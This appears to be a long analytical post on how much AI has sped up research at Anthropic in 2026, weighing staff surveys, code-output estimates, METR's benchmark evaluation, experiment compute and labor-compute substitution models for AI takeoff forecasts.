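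In May 2026, METR criticized the survey of 16 employees that Anthropic had used to argue that Opus 4.6 posed little risk of automating research. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the lowest probability that respondents could choose was "less than 50%", which covers everything from impossible to nearly even odds. Five respondents initially chose a higher probability, and Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify their answers. One of them never directly answered the question, and Anthropic originally counted that person as a no.

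Staff also read at the start of the survey that it would help decide whether the model had reached a risk threshold, and one heading referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". These flaws would tend to make AI look weaker, whereas self-reported productivity tends to make it look stronger, so no single correction would fix all of Anthropic's surveys. METR also objected to the question because AI could do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyze the results while humans still chose the direction of research. Progress would then speed up enormously before AI had completely replaced anyone.

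### Greenblatt's estimate of 1.55

In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued that the 4x figure for Mythos couldn't be researcher uplift. Greenblatt estimated the uplift at about 1.55x, or 1.75x for research engineering alone, up from about 1.3x for Opus 4.5. Greenblatt based this estimate on talking to Anthropic employees and using the models, and had low confidence in it. Employees who had thought carefully about the definition seemed to Greenblatt to put the uplift closer to 1.5x than to 4x.

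If Greenblatt had come to believe the 4x figure, his median forecast for the arrival of the Automated Coder would have moved from four years away to about 1.3 years. Most of that shift would have come from learning that AI was already much further along than he had thought, and only a little from expecting faster progress afterward.

Anthropic's leadership also gave lower figures than its staff. In February 2026, the median employee surveyed reported a doubling, while chief executive Dario Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that coding models gave a total speedup of perhaps 15–20%. If Amodei meant overall AI progress, Redwood's weights for labor and compute imply an uplift of about 1.5.

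If Anthropic's staff overestimated their speed by as much as the developers in the 2025 trial did, the corrected figure would be about 2.7. Lowering it to 1.55 requires a second discount, for work that AI makes fast but that adds little to research. That discount is plausible, but nobody outside Anthropic has measured it.

By the autumn, Greenblatt's view looked too conservative. An uplift of 1.55 implies, again with Redwood's weights, that overall progress is about 1.2 times as fast. That is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that Greenblatt had expected for 2026, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR's November estimate was about 2, although a pace of 1.3 wouldn't have surprised its evaluators. The estimate of 1.55 could still have been right in April if uplift then rose quickly.

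### Inferring uplift from code output

Kwa tried to avoid self-reports by starting from a measured quantity, the eightfold rise in the code Anthropic's contributors merge per day. If researchers used to spend a share β of their time coding, and coding and other work combine in Cobb-Douglas form, an M-fold rise in code multiplies the value of their work by M^β. With M = 8 and β = 1/2, the uplift is √8, or about 2.8.

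More code may be worth little without more of everything else, so Kwa repeated the calculation with the CES form and got nearly the same answer. Here σ measures how readily coding can replace a researcher's other work, and is separate from the σ for labor and compute.

| σ between coding and other work | Implied coding speedup | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
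| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

If coding and other research work are complements, researchers soon have more code than they can use, so they shift their time to other work. They could then produce eight times as much code only if AI had made coding enormously faster, which would also free up many hours for other work. If the two are substitutes, researchers spend most of their time coding, and a much smaller speedup would explain the same output. The implied gain in overall productivity is therefore about the same in both cases.

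They cancel this well only because code output has risen by a factor close to the one at which σ has no effect, which is about e², or 7.4. The next table applies Kwa's equations to Anthropic's earlier quarters and to a hypothetical twentyfold rise.

| Period | Code per contributor | Uplift if σ = 0.5 | Uplift if σ = 1 | Uplift if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.5x | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
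| First quarter of 2026 | 5.8x | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 8x | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| Hypothetical | 20x | 3.4 | 4.5 | 6.0 |

At 20x code output, the method would leave a range of 3.4 to 6.0, so it will become less useful as code output grows. Anthropic could narrow the range by publishing how much time its researchers spend coding, since each value of σ implies a different share of time. Kwa already considers a σ below 0.5 unlikely, because it would mean that researchers spend less than 17% of their time on code.

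The result depends much more on β, the share of researchers' time that coding took up before AI. Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median answer of the people he asked, and says he is very unsure of it. The eightfold rise implies an uplift of 1.9 if the share was 30% and 4.3 if it was 70%.

### Does eight times the code mean eight times the useful code?

AI may need more lines of code to do the same job. In METR's first trial, developers allowed to use AI wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task. The middle of that range, 1.83, would cut the eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output to about 4.4-fold. Kwa replies that AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code when output was 2.5 times the old level, and that the newer models don't seem much wordier than Opus, so the later rise from 2.5x to 8x must be mostly real. But he concedes that researchers who produce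 code very quickly may stop reading it, which could make it longer still.

Much of the new code may also be barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool for drawing the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing all of a project's statistics for one check. To allow for this, he built a version of the model in which AI speeds up low-stakes code much more than high-stakes code. The uplift fell to between 2.3 and 2.7, or between 1.8 and 2.1 with the discount for wordiness as well.

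Kwa also argues that even trivial code has some value, or researchers wouldn't spend time on it. If AI lets someone write a trivial tool 25 times as fast, and they choose to write it, code that would have taken an hour without AI should be worth at least 4% of an hour of ordinary coding. Some of the additional code is clearly worth more than that. According to Brinsa, one Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to implement and now try far more ideas.

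This defense assumes that researchers spend their time sensibly, but they may write more code because coding with AI is fun or because managers notice it. Kwa accepts that such habits probably have a larger effect as uplift rises, but expects the real gains to matter more. His reply is weakest here, since the developers in the 2025 trial chose to use AI when it was slowing them down. He points out that part of their problem was inexperience, which doesn't apply at Anthropic.

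Nate Rush, one of Kwa's colleagues at METR, thinks that modest versions of these problems are enough to defeat the argument. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is around 2.7-fold and the uplift is about 1.6, close to Greenblatt's figure. With β at one half, uplift is the square root of the real increase, so it is below 2 whenever the real increase is less than fourfold, which is half the measured increase. Some of the code also goes into products such as Claude Code, which earn money without directly advancing research.

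After these adjustments, Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5 from coding agents alone. Help with other work would raise it. If AI made everything besides coding 1.3 times as fast, the basic estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. A range of 1.6 to 3.2 seems fair for the second quarter of 2026, and Anthropic could narrow it considerably by checking a sample of its old and new code for length and usefulness.

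Evidence from later in the year suggests a higher uplift. Fable 5's 1.8-fold advantage over Opus 4.6 is much larger than the 1.2-fold step Greenblatt estimated between Opus 4.5 and Mythos, though the fixed task favored AI. If AI caused the doubling in Anthropic's pace of progress, Cotra's calculation implies an uplift of about 4x to 9x. An uplift of 3x or more by October is therefore likely, though no direct measurement confirms it. The Slack polls' figure of 12x is probably far too high.

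### What the models expected by late 2026

The takeoff models don't all forecast the same kind of uplift, so comparing them takes some conversion.

| Model | Forecast for about the end of 2026 | Approximate researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 scenario | Software speedup of 2 | 3.5, with Redwood's labor exponent |
| Kokotajlo's August 2026 estimates | Coding uplift of just under 3 | 1.7, if coding is half the work and AI helps with nothing else |
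| METR's simpler model | AI does 37–83% of research tasks | 1.6 to 5.8 |
| Davidson's compute-centric model, original inputs | Full automation still 17 years away | Probably close to 1 |
| Forethought's simulations and GATE | None | None |

The figures for METR's simpler model start from Kwa's estimates for January 2026 and assume effective compute grew 13-fold a year. The range is wide because Kwa was unsure both where AI stood in January and how steeply automation rises with effective compute.

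These measurements count against the slowest forecasts. By April, even Greenblatt's cautious estimate of uplift was above 1.2. If uplift had still been 1.1 or 1.2 at the end of 2026, Davidson's original median of 2043 for full automation would look much more plausible than it does, and the AI 2027 scenario would look doubtful.

Measuring uplift above about 1.5 does little to discriminate between the remaining models. A value of 3 fits the AI 2027 scenario, but it is also near the middle of the range for METR's simpler model, which doesn't include superhuman research taste. The measurements are also too imprecise to separate nearby forecasts. Kokotajlo put coding uplift at 2 in August 2026, while Kwa's basic calculation put it at 8 a few months earlier. Kokotajlo's curve doesn't reach 8 until about October 2027. Rush's discounts reduce Kwa's figure to 2.7, which the curve reaches around December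 2026. The choice of discount therefore shifts an uplift-based estimate of when the Automated Coder will arrive by about ten months.

The growth rate of uplift doesn't help much to distinguish the models either. In METR's simpler model, the part of researcher uplift above 1 doubles every 5 to 14 months, and the fast end of that range is almost the same as Kokotajlo's five-month doubling for coding uplift. The people METR surveyed estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, but they forecast only 2.5 times for March 2027. These figures imply that the part above 1 took about seven months to double up to March 2026 and would take about 20 months after that. Such a slowdown would be evidence against Kokotajlo's forecast, but survey respondents have a poor record of judging even their present speed.

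If the gains from Opus 4.5 that staff reported in surveys were real, even AI 2027 underestimated progress, according to a remark quoted in a LessWrong post by wunan. Yet the AI 2027 team estimated that the software speedup at the end of 2025 was well behind their scenario. Either the self-reports were too high or extra labor contributed very little to software progress, and uplift data can't distinguish between the two.

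The second possibility matters more for takeoff. Two labs could have the same productivity uplift from AI, but if labor contributes less to research progress at one of them, that lab could automate the rest of its work and still face a slow takeoff. A lab would have to measure how fast its models were improving to find out which kind it was.

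## Whether AI development has sped up, and how much of that is due to AI

METR has made the most direct measurement so far of how fast one lab's models are improving. From mid-August to late October 2026, it had a team at Anthropic equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. The team didn't get to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could decline individual requests, but Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations.

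Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where it is clear what a good result looks like. They would not have been surprised by a pace 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

### The benchmark evidence

The public evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. In METR's main analysis, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

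The interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score. The index also depends on an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, which affects how many points a model earns for solving the hardest tasks. When METR varied this assumption, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. Anthropic's models are also close to the maximum score on more and more of the benchmarks, so further gains are harder to measure.

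The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. The gap may be because the figures for Anthropic's earlier progress were too low, which would exaggerate the later speedup, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other labs do. The difference matters because a pace of 1.4 is close to what many people already expected for 2026, while a pace of 2 surprised even the AI 2027 team.

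The result also depends on where the new trend starts. In spring 2026, Anthropic calculated that AECI growth had risen 1.86-fold, from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, if the new trend started with Claude Opus 4.5, and more than fourfold if it started one model later, with Opus 4.6. The fourfold figure rested almost entirely on one model, Claude Mythos Preview, which scored about six points above the old trend. Opus 4.7, released soon afterward, was only one point above it.

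At that time, a one-time jump at Mythos explained the data well. Mowshowitz argues that this explanation still fits the public models alone, but that the unreleased models in METR's data rule it out. Adding recent internal models also raised the estimate, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card to 1.9.

A jump and a lasting acceleration could both have happened. dprkay's Shortform on LessWrong refits METR's graph and finds that the data match a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, or 1.69 times if Mythos took ten weeks to affect Anthropic's research. dprkay suspects that the pace was about 1.5 times the earlier rate for much of 2026 and reached 2 times only recently. The error bars are too wide to confirm this, but a gradual rise would be better evidence for a feedback loop than a single step from 1 to 2, because AI's contribution would still be growing.

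### The August report and the redactions

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said a speedup above 2 was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

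The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. As Cotra describes it, Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the increase is plausibly due to AI rather than to compute or other inputs. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July 15 models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on November 10 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed. The filing therefore isn't independent confirmation that progress has already doubled in speed.

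Outsiders can't check much of METR's case because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The estimates of algorithmic progress would be especially useful for comparing takeoff models because they measure software progress separately from training compute. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other labs how to go faster.

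METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it used Anthropic's models for free in this work. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in the future if it criticized redactions. None of this suggests that METR inflated the estimate. But someone who relies only on the public evidence should put more weight on the range of 1.1 to 2.9 than METR does, and be less confident in a figure near 2.

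### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that about 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI. It thought other factors had played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Two of the eleven researchers METR quoted mentioned hiring as a possible cause, and one considered it probably the biggest factor. Hiring can explain faster progress only if it also sped up, or if the new researchers were unusually good, since a steadily growing staff is already part of the old trend. Another researcher preferred an explanation that Anthropic redacted and labeled only as a non-AI factor. Labs may also have gained from using a larger share of their training compute for reinforcement learning, even without faster growth in the total.

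AI wasn't yet making highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers told METR about early signs that it might soon. If AI caused most of the acceleration, it did so mainly by helping human researchers work faster and try more ideas.

#### The case for experiment compute

The most specific objection to METR's 80% concerns experiment compute, which researchers use to test those ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a lab has a strong incentive to expand its experiment compute when its researchers speed up. METR's statement about training compute doesn't rule out such an expansion. One researcher told METR that the only remaining bottlenecks were ideas and compute, not code.

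Tadepalli uses the same weights as Greenblatt and Redwood Research, so software progress is proportional to:

labor^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

Suppose AI makes each researcher K times as productive. Extra compute becomes more valuable because the lab has more good ideas to test. If each additional unit of compute costs the same as before, the lab should keep buying until it has K times as much. Software progress then speeds up by a factor of K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K. For example, if K is 2.5, the productivity gain alone makes software progress about 1.66 times as fast, and the extra compute multiplies that by about 1.51.

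On a logarithmic scale, labor contributes 55% of the gain and compute 45%. Tadepalli applies this split to METR's 80%. AI's share then falls to 44%, compute accounts for 36%, and 20% remains unexplained, according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument.

The result depends on the price of extra compute. A lab has to buy more chips or take them from final training runs and paying customers, and the cost of doing this probably rises as it adds more, as Tadepalli acknowledges. The table shows what the same formula gives if the marginal cost rises by various amounts each time experiment compute doubles. The last column assumes, as Tadepalli does, that METR's 80% includes the effects of both AI labor and extra compute.

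| Marginal cost when compute doubles | AI labor's share of the joint gain | AI labor's share of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 55% | 44% |
| 1.5 times as high | 72% | 57% |
| 2 times as high | 78% | 62% |
| 2.5 times as high | 81% | 64% |

The claim that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration is therefore fragile, because AI's share returns to half if the cost rises by just 15% per doubling. But AI's share of the joint gain reaches 80% only if the cost rises about 2.5-fold per doubling. If labor and compute are complements, AI's share stays below 75% even if the cost rises fourfold per doubling.

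METR's figure could also be correct if Anthropic was slow to move compute toward experiments. But AI labor would account for 80% of the joint gain only if Anthropic had made less than a third of the optimal adjustment after a year. Tadepalli finds that hard to believe, since deciding how to use compute is one of a frontier lab's main concerns.

A much higher weight on labor, around 0.9, would also support METR's case. But Epoch AI's estimates suggest a lower weight, because labs spend more on research compute than on research staff. With the one-third weight Epoch AI used for OpenAI's labor, AI labor would account for only about a quarter of the acceleration if compute rose in proportion.

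#### Did experiment compute rise enough?

Tadepalli's argument shows what a lab would want to do, which is weaker evidence than a measurement of what Anthropic did. Experiment compute was already growing during METR's baseline period, so it can explain an acceleration only if it rose above its old trend. With Redwood's weights, if experiment compute rises in proportion to researcher productivity, both would have to be about 2.5 times their old trends to double the overall pace.

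Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. If total spending stayed on this trend of fourfold annual growth, experiment compute could be 2.5 times its trend level only if its share of the total had also risen 2.5-fold. That would be impossible if experiments already took more than 40% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. A smaller increase seems more likely, unless total compute also grew faster than usual.

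Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing how it divided its compute before and after October 2025. METR had planned to check the split between capabilities and safety research, which might have helped, but Anthropic dropped the check before METR reached a conclusion. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting compute allocation and the share of AI research that AI performs, and gives a snapshot of both. Testing Tadepalli's explanation would also require comparable allocation figures from the baseline period.

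The two sides may also disagree less than their percentages suggest. If Anthropic moved compute toward experiments because AI gave its researchers more ideas to test, then without AI neither gain would have happened. Tadepalli considers it possible that METR credited AI with both gains, which would be a reasonable answer to what caused the acceleration.

For forecasting takeoff, however, the direct contribution of labor matters more, because a lab can't raise experiment compute above trend forever. Suppose uplift later grows from 2.5 to 10. Software progress becomes 10 times as fast as it was before AI if compute keeps rising in proportion, but only about 5.4 times as fast if compute stays at the same multiple of its trend.

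### From a doubled pace to researcher uplift

Cotra assumes that AI labor alone made software progress 2 to 3 times as fast, and on that basis estimates that researcher uplift is 4 to 9 at first and about 10 once the easier ideas are used up.

The answer depends heavily on the starting figure. The next table uses Redwood's assumption that software provides two thirds of normal progress, and shows the uplift for two weights on labor, assuming experiment compute stays on trend. The lower weight, 0.21, is the middle value in METR's simpler timelines model.

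| Capability pace caused by AI | Software speedup | Uplift if labor's weight is 0.55 | Uplift if labor's weight is 0.21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.45 | 2.0 | 6 |
| 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 9 |
| 1.7 | 2.05 | 3.7 | 30 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 80 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 | over 700 |

With Redwood's weight, even the paces that wouldn't have surprised METR, 1.3 and 3, imply uplifts that differ sixfold. If experiment compute rose in proportion to uplift, the uplift needed for a given pace is much lower and equals the software speedup. An uplift of 2.5 would then double the overall pace. Kwa's central estimate for the second quarter of 2026, based on counting code, was also about 2.5. Extra compute could therefore explain why METR found such fast progress when the more careful estimates of uplift were fairly low. Uplift may also have risen between the spring and October.

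Cotra finds it striking that an uplift of about 10-fold is close to the roughly 12-fold gain reported by Anthropic's staff. The agreement is weak support for either number, because the staff figure comes from informal polls that probably overstate uplift, and the 10-fold estimate depends on how long AI has been driving the faster pace.

The uplift needed to double the overall pace can rise steeply the longer a lab sustains that pace. This example uses Redwood's weights, software efficiency that normally triples each year, and an r of 0.96, which is Epoch AI's estimate from OpenAI's growth. It assumes no penalty for parallel work. An uplift of 5.3 is enough to double the pace at first, but maintaining it takes an uplift of about 11 or 12 after three months, about 25 after six months, and about 120 after a year.

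Nobody reports an uplift close to 120, so AI labor alone is unlikely to have doubled Anthropic's pace for the whole year since October 2025. The evidence fits better if AI's contribution came more recently and other factors caused much of the early acceleration, as METR concluded. An r well above 0.96 would also lower the required uplift, because ideas would be getting harder to find at a slower rate.

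Observations in 2027 could help discriminate between the takeoff models. If Anthropic's pace stays at 2 while researcher uplift barely rises and experiment compute stays on its old trend, the returns to software research are probably higher than Epoch AI's estimate, which would favor a fast takeoff. If the pace falls back toward 1 despite steady uplift, the acceleration was either partly a one-time gain or subject to strongly diminishing returns.

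### How the AI 2027 authors read the result

Lifland and colleagues attribute a 1.7-fold pace to AI. Counting 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives almost the same figure, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74. With Redwood's weights, this pace requires an uplift of about 3.7, or more if the faster pace has lasted for several months.

They put Anthropic five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, but a simpler conversion gives a lead of about two months as of November. The scenario attributes half of normal progress to software, so overall progress at 1.7 times the normal pace corresponds to software progress at 2.4 times its normal pace. The scenario's fictional lab passes that level around the start of January 2027.

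METR's result was the biggest reason that all of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. But their own model had put the chance of an AI-driven speedup that large at less than 4%, even with Kokotajlo's parameters.

An observation can discriminate between the fast and slow models even if both gave it a low probability. If a slower model had given this one a 0.5% chance, the likelihood ratio would be as high as 8 in favor of Kokotajlo's version. But such a surprising result also makes it more likely that the measurement is wrong or that neither model includes the real cause. This is quite possible under METR's analysis, since if AI caused half of the speedup and the overall pace were 1.4, the AI-driven pace would be only about 1.2, well within what people expected.

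### What slower models can accommodate

A forecast in which AI contributes almost nothing to AI research until the late 2030s is now very hard to defend. Davidson's compute-centric model with its original inputs comes close to that forecast, with a median date of 2043 for full automation. The model can still produce a large acceleration before then. In its median simulation, software progress is about 2.4 times as fast two years before full automation as ten years before it. If Anthropic's software speedup is about that large and AI caused it, the model would suggest full automation in roughly 2028.

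METR's simpler model is harder to reconcile with a large AI-driven speedup. With its middle weight on labor, a pace of 1.7 requires an uplift of about 30, far above the 1.6 to 5.8 that the model implied for the end of 2026. If AI raised the pace only to 1.3, the required uplift is about 6, just outside that range. The all-developer estimate therefore fits the model much better than the Anthropic-only one. Above-trend experiment compute would also improve the fit, because compute has a much larger weight than labor in this model.

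In Forethought's semi-endogenous simulations, Davidson and Houlden's low estimate of the initial speedup was 2. If AI has already doubled the pace of software progress while humans still direct the work, full automation should speed it up by more than that. Evidence of such a doubling would mainly change the estimate of the initial speedup and leave r about as uncertain as before.

Models with a strict compute bottleneck are easier to test. If σ is 0.5 and labor and compute have equal weights, AI labor can at most double the rate of software progress, which limits the overall pace to about 1.67 with Redwood's software share. METR's estimate of 2 would exceed that limit if AI labor caused the whole acceleration, but the 1.7 attributed to AI is too close to the limit to be decisive. The manufacturing value of σ, 0.7, is easily compatible with a pace of 1.7, which would require a labor uplift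 of about 6.

The same doubled pace could therefore be followed by very different amounts of further acceleration. Suppose AI labor has raised Anthropic's pace to 1.7, and its productivity then rises another tenfold while experiment compute stays on trend. The pace rises to only about 2.6 if σ is 0.7, but to about 5 with Redwood's weights. These estimates leave out the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

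## Whether AI labor can replace compute for experiments

If Anthropic's AI labor became another ten times as productive, the company's progress could speed up a little or a lot, depending on σ, which measures how well labor can replace experiments.

### When software growth explodes at fixed compute

Whitfill and Wu's conditions for explosive growth apply when AI can fully replace human researchers and experiment compute stays fixed. Growth is explosive if the speed of software progress is proportional to software efficiency raised to a power greater than 1. The table gives that power for φ = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and a weight on compute, γ, of 0.45.

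| σ | Condition for explosive growth | Exponent in the example | Each doubling takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | 1.1 | 7% less time |
| 1 | φ + (1−γ)λ > 1 | 0.83 | 13% more time |
| Below 1 | φ > 1 | 0.5 | 41% more time |

The same research process therefore explodes or fizzles depending on σ alone.

### One dataset, two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from how four labs (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) divided their spending between staff and compute from 2014 to 2024. Their 27 observations each covered one lab in one year. A lab minimizing its costs will shift toward whichever input gets cheaper, and σ measures how strongly it shifts. If σ is 2.58, a doubling of wages relative to the price of compute would lead a lab to use about six times as much compute per employee. If σ is 0.5, compute per employee would rise only 41%.

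The estimated elasticity of substitution between labor and compute was 2.58 when raw compute was treated as the input. Compute had become much cheaper relative to wages, and labs had responded by spending a larger share of their budgets on it. If labor and compute were complements, compute's share should have fallen along with its price.

Their second version assumes that the useful input is the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning those close in size to the lab's largest training runs. Those runs grew so quickly that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though each unit of compute became cheaper. Labs spent a larger share of their budgets on these experiments even as the relative price rose, which is what we would expect if experiments and labor were complements. The estimated σ was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate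 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labor is useless without extra experiments.

Whitfill and Wu also ran several checks.

| Sample or method | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Adjusted compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
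| Correcting for two-way causation with local wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but the estimates in the second column vary more than that suggests. The estimate from 2020 onward has a standard error of about 0.65, so it's compatible with labor and compute being either substitutes or complements. With adjusted compute prices, the estimate falls below 1. Adjusting prices in this direction makes sense if better algorithms also make experiments cheaper, because the effective price of compute would then have fallen faster than the rental price of chips.

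The data on compute are the weakest part. The labs don't publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed this compute was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year, nine times as much as final training runs.

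An error in the ratio would not matter if the ratio had stayed constant over the decade. But a constant ratio also assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments a lab could run never changed. Research compute then cancels out of the second regression, and the estimate of σ depends only on whether headcount moved with relative prices after controlling for training compute. This is very indirect evidence about what would happen if labor grew faster than the number of experiments.

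The other inputs are rough too. The headcounts include operations and product staff, many of the wages come from job postings and salary websites, and Whitfill and Wu had to guess which chips each lab was using.

It isn't clear which version to prefer. The raw-compute version has better data, but if it were correct, controlling for the size of training runs shouldn't change the answer, and doing so changes it completely. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. Neither estimate is strong evidence for a fast or a slow takeoff.

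### The argument from other industries

Epoch AI's compute-bottleneck argument is based on one estimate of how readily labor replaces capital, an elasticity of 0.7 from manufacturing. Davidson, writing for Forethought, reports that economists' estimates range from about 0.45 to 0.87. The table shows the fastest possible software progress, relative to today's, if compute is fixed, labor is unlimited and the two have equal weights.

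| σ | Maximum software speedup |
|---|---|
| 0.45 | 1.8 |
| 0.67 | 4 |
| 0.83 | 32 |
| 0.87 | 100 |
| 0.91 | 1,000 |

Even taken at face value, the economic estimates of σ do little to distinguish fast from slow takeoff, because the ceiling rises so steeply as σ approaches 1. A value at the low end of the estimates would stop a takeoff almost immediately, while one at the high end, roughly the value in the AI Futures Model, would allow an extremely fast takeoff.

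Davidson expects σ to be higher in AI research than in manufacturing for several reasons. Economists usually estimate σ from data in which the ratio of labor to capital varies only about twofold, while automated research could raise that ratio by several orders of magnitude. Their data also reflect the effect of adding workers, but not of making workers smarter or faster.

Estimates of σ also tend to be higher over longer periods. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that firms at first can't make good use of a sudden influx of labor, but eventually invent production methods that suit it. Davidson thinks fast-thinking AIs could reorganize AI research this way in days or weeks. That seems optimistic, since a lab would need experiments to find out whether its new methods work. But if Davidson is right, an estimate of σ made soon after a jump in AI labor would be too low, and an early compute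 bottleneck could be temporary.

Davidson also argues that a bottleneck would stop progress only if it blocked every low-compute route to better AI. A lab might still learn from small experiments, build better software tools around existing models, or have its models generate their own training data.

Cunningham and colleagues describe how AI labor could fail to replace compute for experiments. Suppose training depends on two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can easily improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated that process's compute use, overall efficiency would only double. Some of the easy improvements are also limited. For example, if the low-level code that runs on a lab's chips is already 50% efficient, better code can at most double its speed. Growth would then speed up only until the easy improvements ran out. They expect AI to help most where results take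 few resources to check, such as making models run faster, and less with new architectures.

Davidson thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, and that the exact value within this range matters little until research labor has grown about 100,000-fold. The formula implies that it matters somewhat earlier. With a thousand times the labor and equal weights, software progress is 32 times as fast if σ is 1, but only about 10 times as fast if σ is 0.83. Even a tenfold speedup is large, so Davidson's conclusion that compute is unlikely to block the early stages still holds if the range is right.

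### When better software makes experiments cheaper

A constant elasticity describes how labor and compute combine at one moment. A model could instead track how accumulated ideas change the value of a fixed stock of chips over time. Better algorithms may let a lab run both more AI researchers and more experiments on the same chips.

Let δ be the percentage by which useful experiment capacity grows when software efficiency rises by 1%. The conditions for explosive growth at fixed compute then become easier to meet, as long as δ is between 0 and 1:

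- If σ is above 1, the condition is still φ + λ > 1.
- If σ is 1, it becomes φ + (1−γ)λ + δγλ > 1.
- If σ is below 1, it becomes φ + δλ > 1.

With the same example values as before, growth is explosive at σ = 1 if δ is above 0.63, meaning each doubling of software efficiency reduces the compute needed for a useful experiment by at least 35%. If σ is below 1, δ must exceed 0.83, which corresponds to a reduction of at least 44%. Software growth can therefore explode even when labor and compute are complements, and it doesn't require φ to exceed 1, which would be implausible.

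AI researchers might become more capable as well as more numerous. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency gives a lab twice as many AI researchers, each twice as productive. Growth in the example would then be explosive at σ = 1 even if experiments never needed less compute. If σ is below 1, better researchers can't remove the ceiling unless they also find ways to learn from experiments that use less compute.

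People disagree about δ for much the same reasons as about σ. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* raises the possibility that software progress does little to reduce the compute that experiments need, which would put δ near 0. Davidson claims that doubling efficiency doubles the number of experiments, which would make δ 1, at least for experiments on AI of a fixed capability. If only experiments that use, say, 1% of the lab's compute are useful, δ is 0, because the lab can never run more than 100 at once.

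A lab could avoid that limit for a while by keeping the capability of its test models fixed and using less and less compute to reach it. It could then apply all the improvements to one large training run, if they still work at that scale.

### How much uplift it takes to tell

The next table compares two values of σ, with experiment compute fixed and a weight of 0.55 on labor. The last column gives the likelihood ratio in favor of σ = 1 if the measured software speedup exactly matches the prediction for σ = 1. It assumes that measurements are typically off by a factor of 1.25.

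| Researcher uplift | Speedup if σ = 1 | Speedup if σ = 0.5 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.46 | 1.38 | 1.04 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 30 |
| 100 | 12.6 | 2.2 | Over 1,000 |

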